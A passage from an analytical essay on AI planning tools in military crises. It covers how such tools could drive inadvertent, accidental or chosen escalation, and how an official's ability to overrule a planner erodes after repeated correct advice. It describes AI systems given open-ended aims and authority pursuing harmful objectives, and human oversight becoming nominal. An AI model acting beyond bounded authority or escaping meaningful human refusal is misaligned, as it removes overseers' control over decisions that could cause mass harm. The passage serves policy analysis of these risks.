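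The effect is hardest to judge when both sides use AI planners. Two capable planners might each predict that the other would match any escalation, which would lower p₁ and make the first step less attractive. But each would have to predict the behavior of software that the other side keeps secret. AI Frontiers expects opposing military systems to meet for the first time in a live crisis. The way CSIS players acted when they lacked information about Purple's AI gives some idea of how people would react.

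The total number of accidents can also rise while the rate per decision falls. A planner that makes a tenth as many mistakes per decision but twenty times as many decisions makes twice as many mistakes overall.

Among the advisory tools of 2026, AI seems most likely to worsen misperception. The tools are good enough for officials to rely on but still produce convincing errors, and the ship incident shows this sequence up to the last check. In a conventional war with a nuclear power, inadvertent escalation could matter as much, because fast targeting would damage shared systems before either side understood the losses. Neither judgement is based on a measured comparison with human staff.

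Chosen escalation will probably overtake inadvertent and accidental escalation if planners become much more capable and governments give them open-ended aims and authority to act. Better forecasts would remove many of the false beliefs and overlooked side effects, but would also help a planner pursue a bad objective as effectively as a good one. If planners instead had bounded aims and took full account of the harm their plans would cause, and a person could refuse those plans, the same capability might reduce escalation overall, as Keay hopes.

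That person's refusal may become harder to count on as planners improve. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a set of slides for a Pugwash conference, Herbert Lin asked what "in the loop" would mean for a president informed only by screens driven by GPT. An official who has seen a planner be right 99 times has little basis for overruling it on the hundredth, especially if any evidence against its advice would also have to come from the planner.
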